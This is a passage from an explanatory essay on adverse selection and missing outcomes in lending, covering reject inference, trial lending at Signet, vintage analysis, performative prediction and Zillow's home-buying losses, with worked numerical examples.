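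Most of the older methods made little difference, and two did serious harm. The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, did best. It discards the refused applicants least like the approved ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those most like the approved ones, because they would add little. It then labels only the clearest cases among the rest, adds more bad ones than good to the data, refits the model and repeats until the results stop improving. In simulations it recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to missing outcomes.

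Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also label only the refused applicants who are close to the approved ones. They report that the method's AUC was competitive in tests on a large set of real loan data, but that ordinary accuracy traded off against a measure designed for reject inference.

Kozodoi and colleagues benefited more from using refused applicants to test a model than from using them to build one. They randomly assigned each refused applicant an outcome, using the default probability implied by an earlier score, then calculated the model's accuracy on all applicants, accepted and refused, and averaged the results over many draws. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. They calculate that choosing an approval rate this way could earn a lender up to 5.7 cents more per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from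 using refused applicants to build the model.

These results come from one lender with very high default rates, and the profits are simulated. Monedo had also automated its approvals, so unrecorded hunches probably had little effect on who got a loan. The same methods could do worse at a bank where staff often overrule the score.

### How refusals preserve an error

A lender's mistaken refusals don't show up in its accounts. If it refuses a whole group, it also gets no repayment data that could correct the mistake. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this censoring, meaning that a system keeps refusing people with certain features however often its model is refitted.

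In one simulation, a group made up 15% of applicants, but the first data set included no one from that group who had repaid. The model refused the whole group in every later round. Its AUC on the data it collected was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that started with representative data. A lender looking at its own records would therefore have preferred the first model, even though its AUC on the full population was 0.660, against 0.756 for the other.

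A temporary policy can have the same effect. In another simulation, the lender changed its approval rule only in the first round, and the model kept refusing the group in every later round. People without a credit history can get stuck this way, because they can't build one without a loan.

Refitting can also make a model appear to improve. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank that repeatedly refits its model to the customers it has approved. Precision (the share of approved people who repay) and recall (the share of good applicants who get approved) both rose over time, while overall accuracy fell slightly. They call the improvement an illusion because the data became less and less representative.

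Bouyamourn and Tolbert, in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, show how such an error can persist even when a lender knows a group's average return. In their model, two groups are equally profitable on average, but a mainstream bank has thinner credit files on the minority group and overestimates how much its returns vary. The bank must also keep the chance of a large loss below a limit.

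In a made-up example, loans to the minority group return $4 per $100 on average, and a mainstream bank will accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than $10. If returns follow a bell curve, it can lend as long as their standard deviation is below (4 + 10) / 1.645, or about $8.50. The true standard deviation is $7, but the bank believes it is $10, so it refuses the group and never finds out. A subprime bank can tolerate more variation because it charges a higher interest rate, so it lends to the group. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that a limited subsidy can solve this problem by covering enough of the mainstream bank's risk for it to start lending and learn the true standard deviation.

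The evidence from 431,551 US mortgage applications in 2024 is only suggestive. Among applicants whose income was missing from the data, lenders refused 57.6% of Black applicants and 23.1% of White applicants. But income was missing for only 2.3% of Black applicants, and lenders still refused 26.1% of Black applicants and 9.8% of White applicants with complete data. So missing income can't explain most of the gap, and the comparison doesn't adjust for credit scores.

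### People who never applied

Suppose the lender in the branch example learned whether each of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. It would then know that the default rate among its 1,000 applicants was 6.4%, not 4.7%. But if it replaced the branch with an app that drew 60% steady and 40% strained applicants, and approved them all, the default rate would be 9.8%.

No form of reject inference could have predicted the 9.8%, because these methods estimate outcomes for people who applied for the old product. The worst-case range of 3% to 43% is likewise certain to contain the default rate for past applicants, but the rate for a new product's applicants could fall outside it. These people may never have contacted the lender before, so it may have no past refusals of theirs to study.

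## How can a lender find out before the losses are large?

A lender can make a small number of the new loans and wait to see how they are repaid, because its files can't show how people it has never dealt with will repay. Some of these loans will go bad, and the lender has to accept those losses to get the information.

### Trial lending

In trial lending, a lender makes some loans partly to learn from them and decides at random who gets what. In one version, it randomly assigns different rates, loan sizes or terms to people it would normally treat alike, as the economists who measured adverse selection did. Comparing how the groups repay doesn't separate adverse selection from moral hazard, but a lender doesn't need to separate them if it only wants to know which offer earns more.

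In the other version, the lender makes loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year and picks 500 of them at random for $1,000 loans. If 20% default, it loses $84 per loan on the usual terms, or $42,000 in all. But suppose a quarter of the refused applicants were turned down only because they had no credit history, and only 3% of them default. The lender would earn about $38 on each of them, or $96,000 a year if it approved all 2,500. The trial includes about 125 such people, just enough to tell a 3% default rate from the break-even rate of 8.3%.

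The 500 have to be a random sample of refused applicants. If a loan officer picked the most promising ones, their default rate would not be representative of the whole group.

### How Signet Bank bought its data

The best-known case of trial lending is Signet, a regional bank in Virginia. O'Reilly's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a data science textbook, describes the case. Around 1990, when US credit cards all had much the same price, Richard Fairbank and Nigel Morris wanted to predict how profitable each customer would be and set the terms accordingly. The big banks turned them down, but Signet agreed. It then found that no bank, including itself, had the necessary data. Banks knew how profitable customers were only on the terms they had already offered, and only for the sort of people they had already accepted.

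So Signet offered different terms to people at random. The share of card balances it wrote off rose from 2.9%, among the lowest in the industry, to almost 6%. Losses continued for a few years while its staff built models, and Signet persisted despite complaints from stakeholders. The card business eventually did so well that Signet spun it off as Capital One.

Capital One's *1996 Annual Report* gives the card business's results from 1991 onward, including the years when it was still part of Signet.

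| Year | Charge-off rate | Average loans | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 5.61% | $1.3 billion | $35 million |
| 1992 | 5.18% | $1.5 billion | $32 million |
| 1993 | 2.09% | $3.3 billion | $110 million |
| 1994 | 1.48% | $6.2 billion | $95 million |
| 1995 | 2.25% | $9.1 billion | $127 million |
| 1996 | 4.24% | $11.3 billion | $155 million |

These figures start too late to confirm the 2.9%, but they fit the rise to almost 6%. If 2.9% was the normal rate and the whole increase came from the tests, the tests cost about $36 million in 1991 and $33 million in 1992, roughly what the business earned after tax in those years. The true cost was probably lower, since the recession of 1990–91 would have raised losses anyway.

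The sudden improvement in 1993 is partly an illusion. Average loans more than doubled that year, which lowered the charge-off rate, as rapid growth did at NextCard. As a share of the previous year's loans, charge-offs fell only from 5.7% in 1992 to 4.7% in 1993, then to 2.8% in 1994. The recovering economy must have helped too.

Signet later used the same approach for personal loans. It mailed people checks for up to $10,000, and cashing a check meant taking out the loan. Gullo reported in *Risky Borrowers Have No Trouble Getting Plastic* (1996) that only people with good credit accepted at first. In American Banker's *Q&A*, Signet's president, Malcolm McDonald, explained that the early mailings had produced too few losses to build a model. The bank therefore deliberately sent two mailings to riskier people. More of them accepted than it had expected, "and that means more bad credit picked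 up".

The two mailings produced $175 million of loans, nearly a quarter of the programme. American Banker's *Losses Mount at Signet And Mellon as Consumer Loan Programs Backfire* reported that by the third quarter of 1995 these loans were losing money at an annual rate of 11.23%. A Signet executive joked that the bank now certainly knew who not to mail to, according to American Banker's *Signet Profit Up 15%; Southern National's Flat*.

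At $10,000 or less per check, $175 million is at least 17,500 loans. Signet needed far more loans than a lender checking a single forecast because it wanted to model many kinds of borrower. But it also let the size of the trial depend on how many people replied, and smaller batches would have given it a chance to stop. Gullo reports that thousands of people defaulted. Signet's spokeswoman called the losses a cost of doing business, but borrowers who had never asked for a loan bore some of that cost.

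### How many loans does a trial need?

In the steady-and-strained example, the lender forecast a default rate of 4.7% and the true rate was 9.8%. Suppose it wants a trial that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if the forecast is right, and catches the problem 80% of the time if the true rate is 9.8%. With p₀ as the forecast rate and p₁ as the true one, the number of loans it needs is approximately

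n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The answer is 138, or about 140 loans. The lender would expect seven defaults among them if the forecast were right and 14 if it were wrong, and would treat 11 or more as an alarm. (The bell curve is a rough approximation with so few defaults. The exact chances are 6.7% for a false alarm and 82% for catching the problem.)

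If the pool is bad, the lender loses about $1,500 on the trial, compared with about $106,000 on a launch of 10,000 loans. The lender needs a larger trial to answer harder questions.

| What the lender wants to know | Loans needed |
|---|---|
| Is the default rate 9.8% and not the forecast 4.7%? | 140 |
| The same, compared with the old product over the same months | 640, half of each product |
| Is the default rate 9.8% and not the break-even 8.3%? | 2,300 |

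The second row allows for the economy, which could push both products above the forecast. The figure in the third row is larger because the two rates are so close. A lender can therefore learn from fairly few loans that its forecast is wrong, but needs many more to be sure that the product loses money.

Time is a more serious limit than the number of loans. If the first payment is due after a month, no loan can be 90 days overdue until about the fourth month, and many borrowers who default will keep paying for much longer. Suppose a fifth of all defaults occur in the first six months. A lender that wanted an answer by then would be comparing default rates of 0.9% and 2.0%, and would need about 730 loans instead of 140. A larger trial can give an answer somewhat sooner, but the lender still has to wait for borrowers to default.

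The people in a trial may also differ from those who come later. Banks often run trials by post. The FDIC's *Marketing and Acquisition*, a 2007 chapter of its manual for examiners, reports that response rates to card mailings had fallen to 0.2% by early 2006. At that rate, a bank would need to send 70,000 letters to get 140 borrowers. A public launch isn't limited to people on a mailing list, and the FDIC warns that online marketing, where a bank often relies on people seeking it out, may lead to adverse selection.

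Suppose the invited borrowers are 85% steady and 15% strained. Their default rate is 5.6%, and a trial of 140 loans would raise no alarm about five times in six. The public launch then draws the mix of 60% steady and 40% strained borrowers, whose default rate is 9.8%. A larger trial by post would only measure the 5.6% rate more precisely.

When Capital One moved online, Morris, one of its managers, said in American Banker's *To Be Or Not To Be On Web?* that lenders couldn't simply transfer methods developed for direct mail, because "the Internet is an adversely selected population on a giant scale". He thought a lender had to run tests online first, then either design products for those customers or refuse them.

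A better trial would open the product to everyone in a few randomly chosen towns, with the advertising and approval speed planned for the full launch. It would still miss some effects of a national launch. Brokers may not bother to learn the rules of a small programme, for example, and word that approval is easy takes time to spread.

### Which signs appear first?

On the first day, a lender can compare the scores, debts and sales channels of new applicants with those of past applicants. If the mix has changed, the lender can reweight its forecast before making any loans. This comparison can't detect a change in risk that those data don't capture.

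A lender can measure take-up in each score band within days or weeks. Suppose take-up falls from 50% to 30% in the best band but stays at 50% in the worst. The safest applicants are probably finding better terms elsewhere, and if so, the safer people within each band may be leaving too. The lender can't yet confirm that the mix within bands has changed, but it has a reason to slow its lending. Unexpectedly high take-up also deserves attention, as it did at Signet, although the offer may just be good.

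Breeden and Leonova (2023), in *Macroeconomic Adverse Selection in Machine Learning Models of Credit Risk*, mention that some lenders use missed first payments, which appear after a month or so, as an early warning. Missed first payments are rare, so the lender needs more loans to detect a change in them than to compare final default rates. If 0.5% of the old borrowers missed their first payment, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 480 loans by the formula above. A missed first payment can also mean fraud or a mistake in setting up the payment, so it is worth phoning the borrower before drawing conclusions.

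Defaults are the last warning sign to appear, and a lender has to compare them between loans of the same age. A vintage is all the loans made in the same month or quarter, tracked together as they age. If 2% of one vintage has defaulted after six months and 3% of an older vintage has defaulted after 18 months, the newer one is probably doing worse despite its lower default rate. A lender would miss this if it tracked only a single default rate for all its loans.

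### Loan age, the economy and the borrowers

Lenders use vintage analysis to separate three influences on default. Loans are more likely to fail at certain ages, some months are bad for all borrowers, and some vintages contain riskier borrowers. With several vintages, a lender can largely separate these influences by comparing loans of the same age in different months and loans of different ages in the same month.

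A lender can't completely separate the effects of a loan's age, the date it was made and the current date, because the first two determine the third. The invented figures below show the share of each vintage that defaults in each quarter after the loans were made.

| Loans made in | First quarter of life | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
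| April–June | 1.10% | 1.10% | |
| July–September | 1.21% | | |

Two explanations fit every figure in the table. One is that each vintage has borrowers who are 10% riskier than the last, while the economy is steady and a loan's age makes no difference. The other is that every vintage is equally risky, but the economy makes default 10% more likely each quarter, and loans become about 9% less likely to default with each quarter of age. For the January–March loans, the effects of the economy and age cancel out exactly. The lender would probably need to change its offer if the first explanation is right, but prepare for a recession if the second is.

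In symbols, the usual model adds up an effect of age a, an effect of vintage v and an effect of calendar date t:

F(a) + G(v) + H(t), where t = a + v.

For any number k, the lender can add ka to the first term, add kv to the second and subtract kt from the third without changing the total, because ka + kv − kt = 0. The lender can therefore use the data to estimate bends in each effect, such as a sudden bad month, but not to divide a steady trend among the three effects.

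The lender therefore has to make an assumption. Breeden and Leonova assume that the economy's effect has no steady trend over the period they study, so they attribute any such trend to age and vintage. This is fairly reasonable for data covering 18 years of booms and recessions, but much harder to justify for a product that is 18 months old, since the economy may have been getting worse the whole time. A lender could instead take the effects of age and economic conditions from its older products, which assumes that new borrowers would react to them as those products' borrowers did.

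### US car loans made in 2021 and 2022

Breeden and Leonova applied this method to 1,244,651 car loans that 26 US lenders made between 2005 and 2022. They counted a loan as a default when it first became 60 days overdue. They estimated how much each vintage's defaults differed from what its borrowers' recorded data predicted, after allowing for loan age and the economy. Their models' inputs included credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, debts relative to income, and the interest rate on each loan relative to the lender's average. They included the interest rate because it might reflect something the lender knew but hadn't recorded elsewhere.

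Loans made from February 2021 onward were much riskier than their recorded data predicted. The problem seemed to ease in the second half of 2022, but this improvement is uncertain because the newest loans had only a few months of repayments.

The study tested whether machine learning could explain the gap by finding patterns that simpler models missed, as some people had suggested. The unexplained risk by vintage was very similar whether the researchers used logistic regression, neural networks or boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Among the models that predicted default within 24 months, boosted trees ranked borrowers better, with a Gini of 0.868 against 0.703 for logistic regression, but this did not make up for the missing information.

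Models that predict default within 24 months cannot include the most recent two years of loans, because their outcomes are not yet known. In the study, only 2,428 loans had defaulted that early. The researchers instead compared each loan every month with the normal pattern for its age, which let them use all 55,435 defaults and include recent loans.

Breeden and Leonova call the unexplained risk "macroeconomic adverse selection". They think soaring car prices, and later higher interest rates, drove careful shoppers out of the market and left people who were less flexible or less financially savvy. They believe the same thing happened before the 2009 mortgage crisis. This is plausible, but they had no data on who stayed away. Pandemic relief could also have inflated the credit scores of people who borrowed in 2021. And buyers who paid peak prices could have ended up owing more than their cars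 were worth, which would make it harder to sell the car and repay the loan. Either would make these vintages look worse even if the same sorts of people had been buying cars all along.

### Growing slowly

The FDIC's *Credit Card Program Development*, another chapter of the 2007 manual, advises banks to proceed slowly and test a product long enough to see how it performs. It also acknowledges the pressure on managers to launch before their competitors do.

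Mellon Bank's CornerStone card shows the danger of expanding quickly. Mellon promised to refund customers' interest after 20 years, with smaller refunds sooner, which ought to have appealed to people who planned to keep paying. It issued nearly 700,000 cards within a year and lent $1 billion. According to American Banker, an analyst put the card's losses in the third quarter of 1995 at an annual rate of 12%. He concluded that the people who took it "couldn't have cared less about the interest rebate feature".

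A cap on lending limits losses whatever causes the defaults. If a lender makes no more than 1,000 loans of $1,000, it loses at most $84,000, even if every borrower turns out to be strained. But if the forecast was right, the lender gives up $26,000 for every further 1,000 good loans it turns away.

Staged expansion raises the cap as results come in. Suppose a lender could make 1,000 loans a month but makes only 200 a month for the first year, until it knows how the first borrowers have repaid. If the default rate is 9.8%, the slow start saves about $100,000. If it is 4.7%, the slow start gives up about $250,000. On those figures, caution is worth it only if the lender thinks the bad outcome is more than about 70% likely. But if the bad outcome is a 20% default rate, the slow start saves about $800,000, and even a one-in-four chance justifies it. The lender should therefore worry about how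 bad the pool could get as well as about the most likely outcome. (The calculation assumes that customers it turns away don't come back. It also ignores the possibility that losses put the lender out of business.)

A lender can lose less on each borrower by starting with smaller loans. In 1996 Capital One's average credit limit was $3,100, compared with $5,700 for the industry. The company reported that its cards for students and other specialised groups had lower limits, slower growth and higher running costs, but were very profitable because of their pricing.

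Small loans can lose money even when borrowers repay. Suppose $40 of the $60 cost of a $1,000 loan is for funding and $20 is for processing, which costs the same for a loan of any size. A $200 loan then brings in $24 of interest but costs $28. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses $148, compared with $660 on a $1,000 loan.

The smaller loan may also give a misleading result. Someone who needs $5,000 urgently may not bother to apply for $200, so the riskiest people may apply only when the limit goes up. Others may repay a small loan mainly to qualify for a larger one. Karlan and Zinman found in South Africa that promising borrowers a good rate on future loans reduced default, and promising a bigger loan might do the same. A lender that raises its limits therefore has to check repayment again at each new size.

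### What US bank supervisors say

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk". It recommends that a bank analyse the new use and its limitations and review its existing controls. When products, clients or market conditions change, the bank should check whether the model still performs as expected. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished validating it, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

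This is sensible advice for launching a new loan, but an older warning is more specific. The OCC (1997) reported that examiners had found banks using credit scoring models on products, groups of applicants or areas the models weren't designed for, without checking that they worked. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance.

The new guidance covers machine-learning models that predict default, but not generative AI or AI agents. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about how banks use these. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion of assets, although a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too. The guidance is not binding, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The Federal Reserve adds that supervisors may still act if poor management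 of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

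## What does lending teach about other AI systems put into use?

When a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may take it and fill it up. In an example from the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a family learns that the number of books at home predicts success at school, so it buys more books. In both cases, people's response to a prediction makes it less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of models that change what they predict, which covers the case of a new loan that attracts different borrowers.

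### A model that changes its own population

A modeller normally looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed population. Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying the model changes the population it predicts. Write θ for the model's settings, such as the weights in a logistic regression, and D(θ) for the population that results from using them. D(θ) includes people's outcomes as well as their recorded data. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a penalty for how badly the model predicts person z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population it produces:

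PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the population that the stable model produces. The modeller can check for stability by comparing all the models on that one population, but checking for optimality means judging each model on the population it would produce if deployed, which is much harder to know.

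D(θ) covers every way people might respond. Perdomo and colleagues' lending example is a case of moral hazard, in which a bank forecasts that a customer is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. In their credit simulation, applicants change their records to get a better score, but who applies and whether they repay stay the same. Adverse selection fits too, because D(θ) can include a change in who applies. But for a product launch, θ would have to stand for the whole offer, including the interest rate and the sales channel, since a lender can change its applicant pool without changing its default model.

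### Does retraining settle down?

A lender whose forecasts are too low will usually refit its model to its newest loans. Perdomo and colleagues study what happens if it keeps doing this, each time fitting the model to the population that the previous model produced.

Suppose a lender charges more when it forecasts more defaults, and its default rate is 4% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 4% leads to a default rate of 6%. When the lender raises its forecast to 6%, the default rate rises to 7%. If it keeps matching its forecast to the latest default rate, the next forecasts are 7%, 7.5% and 7.75%, and they approach 8%. The stable model forecasts 8%, because the default rate is then also 8%.

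If each extra point in the forecast added 1.2 points to the default rate instead, the lender's forecasts would rise from 4% to 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and would never catch up with the actual default rate.

The general condition for retraining to converge is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the population moves when the model's settings change. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, as in the example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.5, and the gap to 8% halves with each round.

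Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail if any of their assumptions is false. For example, it can fail when the population changes abruptly. Suppose the lender drops its manual checks whenever it forecasts a default rate below 6%, and brings them back when the forecast is higher. The default rate is 4.7% with checks but 9.8% without them, because the product then attracts the 60/40 mix of steady and strained borrowers. The lender will switch back and forth forever, because each forecast leads to a policy that makes that forecast wrong.

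The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same population. Real applicant pools change for reasons unrelated to the model too, and they respond to a new offer only gradually.

### A stable model can lose money

Suppose a lender charges 12% interest to groups with a forecast default rate below 8%, and 16% to riskier groups. Its old model predicts that 4.7% of the steady-and-strained group will default, so it charges them 12%, but 9.8% default. After retraining, it raises the rate to 16% and expects to earn $26 per $1,000 lent. But if enough steady borrowers leave to make the mix 30% steady and 70% strained, as in the earlier example, 14.9% default. The lender retrains again and still charges 16%, so the same kinds of people borrow and the forecast is now exactly right. The model is stable because further retraining wouldn't change its forecast, but the lender loses $13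 per $1,000 lent.

A lower rate might have made money. Suppose the steady borrowers left because a rival was offering 15%, and most of them would have stayed at 14%, making up 58% of the lender's borrowers. The default rate would then be 10.1%, and the lender would earn about $5 per $1,000. The lender would have to try the lower rate to learn this, because retraining only fits the model's forecast to the people the current rate attracts.

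Even a performatively optimal model can lose money, because the loss it minimizes usually measures prediction error, not profit. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, since it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. But the optimal forecast is 83%, though it makes the chance of heads only 77%. The average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A lender that cared only about accuracy could do something similar by charging risky borrowers so much that nearly all of them defaulted.

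The stable and optimal models are close if the population responds only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. A lender could also define the loss as lost profit, which would make the optimal model the most profitable one. To find it, the lender would still need to know how borrowers would respond to offers it has never made.

### When a classifier changes who applies

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies people who respond to a model by deciding whether to apply. In its main example, a company uses a classifier to screen job applicants. Anyone who passes the screen goes through an accurate test, such as a trial period, and gets the job if qualified. The job is worth 1 to the applicant, and the test costs the applicant c.

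People don't know whether they are qualified or will pass the screen. They know only their group's precision, which is the share of qualified people among its members who pass the screen. They pay for the test only if they pass the screen, so applying is worthwhile if the precision is at least c.

Here is an invented case with two groups of 100 people.

| Group | Qualified | Pass the screen | Pass and are qualified | Precision | Accuracy |
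|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 70% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 90% |

In a test on everyone, the classifier classifies 80% of people correctly. If c is 0.6, only group A applies, and its accuracy in use drops to 70%. The classifier is as accurate for each group as it was in the test, but the group it classifies most accurately doesn't apply. With other numbers, the accuracy could rise.

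Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the company can control which groups apply by adjusting its classifier's precision for each group. To limit this power, they propose a rule that makes groups apply in order of how many of their members are qualified, whatever classifier the company uses. A regulator could then encourage particular groups to apply by subsidising the test.

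This is covariate shift, because whether someone applies depends only on their recorded group. The share of qualified people among those with the same records doesn't change, so there is no hidden risk and no adverse selection.

If people knew whether they were qualified, the company would benefit, because unqualified people would stay away. Passing the screen would only cost them the price of the test. Borrowers who expect to default, by contrast, have more reason to apply, because they get the money now and the lender bears most of the loss. Private knowledge therefore hurts a provider mainly when the provider, rather than the user, bears the loss from a failure.

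### Two simulations from late 2026

A lender that retrains its model sees repayment only from people whom an earlier model approved. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) add this problem to the theory of models that change the population they make predictions about. They prove that retraining only on approved applicants can move the model as far from the right one as its permitted settings allow, even if the population doesn't respond to the model at all.

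In one example, every applicant would repay, but the first model approves only a tenth of them. The approved applicants all share a characteristic and all repay, so retraining gives that characteristic the largest possible weight. If the lender knew that the rejected applicants would also have repaid, the best weight would be zero.

The remedy assumes that people with similar records repay at similar rates. Suppose the chance of repayment changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of credit score. If 90% of approved applicants with a score of 600 repay, then between 85% and 95% of refused applicants with a score of 590 would repay. The remedy fits the model to a smoothed version of the worst case within such ranges.

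Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated applicants, based on FICO data, with 400 rounds of retraining. It made about the same errors as a model given everyone's repayment outcomes, and its settings ended closer to that model's stable settings than those of the competing methods. To use the method, a lender has to know how quickly repayment can change with the score, which it can't learn from approved applicants alone. When the researchers estimated this from 2,000 randomly approved applicants, their estimate was nearly twice the true value, but the average loss rose by only 0.001. A small amount of trial lending might therefore be enough to use the method.

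In the main simulation, the lender's decisions change people's credit scores but not the repayment rate at each score, which is called covariate shift. In an additional experiment, giving more weight to credit scores makes people try harder to repay, and this change in behaviour also changes the repayment rate at each score. Neither simulation includes adverse selection, because nobody in them decides whether to apply.

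*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lending market that seems much closer to adverse selection. The lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, and higher rates drive away safer borrowers. As the model gives more weight to the risk score, the share of borrowers from a riskier group rises to as much as 80%.

But the simulation fixes the chance of default at each risk score, so riskier borrowers also look riskier by their scores. Under its formulas, the overall default rate can rise from 50% to about 58%, and the scores reflect the whole rise, so the lender could predict it by reweighting its old data. This is again covariate shift. Phillips and Raffard, by contrast, found that most of the rise in defaults after a price change is likely not reflected in the scores. To include hidden risk, the simulation would need the default rate at each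 score to depend on the interest rate.

The study mainly examines how certain a lender can be about a model it has retrained several times. A chance error in one round changes who borrows in the next, so errors carry over. With strong feedback, 95% confidence intervals that counted only the latest round's sampling error contained the right value for that round 88.8% of the time. Counting the inherited errors raised this to 94.7%. Intervals around a model fitted only once contained the value where retraining eventually settles 4.4% of the time. A lender that computes its margin of error in the usual way can therefore be far too confident about that value.

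### Zillow's offers to buy homes

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes for cash and resold them. Economists call companies like this "iBuyers". Zillow priced homes largely by algorithm so that it could make offers quickly, and each homeowner could accept the offer or sell in the usual way. Like a lender, Zillow made offers based on recorded data to people who knew more than it did.

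Suppose 100 homes look identical in Zillow's data. Of these, 80 are worth $302,500 and 20 have a flaw, such as a damp basement, that reduces their value to $290,000. The average is $300,000, so an offer of $290,000 seems to leave a margin of $10,000. All 20 owners of flawed homes accept, since they get full value without waiting for a buyer. Of the other 80 owners, only the 10 who are in a hurry accept. The homes Zillow buys are worth $294,167 on average, so its margin is about $4,200 before costs. Its $300,000 valuation is right on average for all 100 homes but too high on average for the 30 it buys.

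On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. Its home-buying division had lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, compared with $118 million in the first half of the year. The loss included a $304 million write-down, because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

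According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down averaged about $31,000 per home bought.

### Was it adverse selection or a bad forecast?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had misread the overheated pandemic market and overpaid. If this explanation is right, Zillow would have lost money even if it had bought homes at random.

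Others pointed to what homeowners knew. A Texas Public Radio programme (2021) blamed details the algorithm missed, such as noisy neighbours or a smelly basement. The economist Gregor Matvos, a guest on the programme, explained that a company making quick offers has no time to value each house precisely. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that without a thorough inspection, these companies rely on what sellers report.

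In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes in the same area at the same time, or about $9,000 on a typical home. A home's basic characteristics and location explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices but only 68% in other sales, which suggests that other buyers used information iBuyers' algorithms lacked.

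The companies bought no homes from the quarter of the market that was hardest to price by formula. Among the homes they bought, they earned the least on those that were hard to price. Adverse selection predicts this, though simple pricing errors could also reduce returns on such homes.

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the market to estimate how much speed and information matter. In the model, iBuyers make about 5% of purchases. If they took 90 days to complete a purchase instead of 15, their share would fall to almost nothing, because sellers come to them for speed. If they were just as fast but couldn't tell good homes from flawed ones, their share would fall to just above 1%. A company can avoid adverse selection by inspecting each home carefully, but the delay loses it most of its customers. A lender that promises money within minutes faces a similar choice between speed and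 careful checks.

This research doesn't establish what went wrong at Zillow in 2021. Its data cover 2013 to 2018, according to an article from Stanford's business school. In its model, the typical cost of a hidden flaw is also only $1,490, about a twentieth of Zillow's write-down per home. That estimate is based on the easily priced homes that iBuyers chose, and according to the study, errors could be much larger elsewhere. But homeowners had always known more than Zillow about their homes, and the losses jumped in a single quarter, so the main cause is more likely that Zillow badly misjudged the market.

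Adverse selection probably made it worse. The pandemic housing market was very hot, and when Buchak and colleagues simulated such a market, owners of good homes mostly stopped selling to iBuyers because they could quickly find an ordinary buyer and avoid the iBuyers' lower price. Few sellers remained, and a larger share of them owned flawed homes.

Forecasting errors can also cause adverse selection when they differ from home to home. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $300,000, and the algorithm offers $310,000 for half of them and $280,000 for the other half. Its average offer is $5,000 below their value. If owners know what their homes are worth, they accept only the high offers, and the company loses $10,000 on every home it buys, even though none has a hidden flaw. A lender suffers the same winner's curse when borrowers accept only its underpriced loans.

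Comparing the homes Zillow bought with similar homes sold in the same areas and months could distinguish between the two explanations. Zillow's homes should have resold for as much as the others if it only misjudged the market, but for less if owners had sold it the worse homes.

### Telling adverse selection from ordinary shift

Many AI products are used by people or for tasks that their developers didn't test them on. This is adverse selection only if users act on something the provider can't see, and doing so raises the provider's costs or the harm the product does. Otherwise it is ordinary distribution shift, which the provider may be able to fix with better data. The home-buying research used real transactions. The studies of performative prediction and self-selection simulated people's responses, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

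A subscription to an AI coding assistant could suffer from adverse selection. Suppose a trial finds that half its users are light users who cost $4 a month to serve, and half are heavy users who cost $20. The average is $12, so a flat price of $15 a month seems to leave a profit of $3 per user. But people know roughly how much they will use the product. If many light users decide it isn't worth $15, so that 80% of subscribers are heavy users, the average cost rises to $16.80 and the company loses $1.80 a month per subscriber. Raising the price could drive away more light users. Unlike a lender, the company can soon see how much each customer uses, and it can charge for usage instead.

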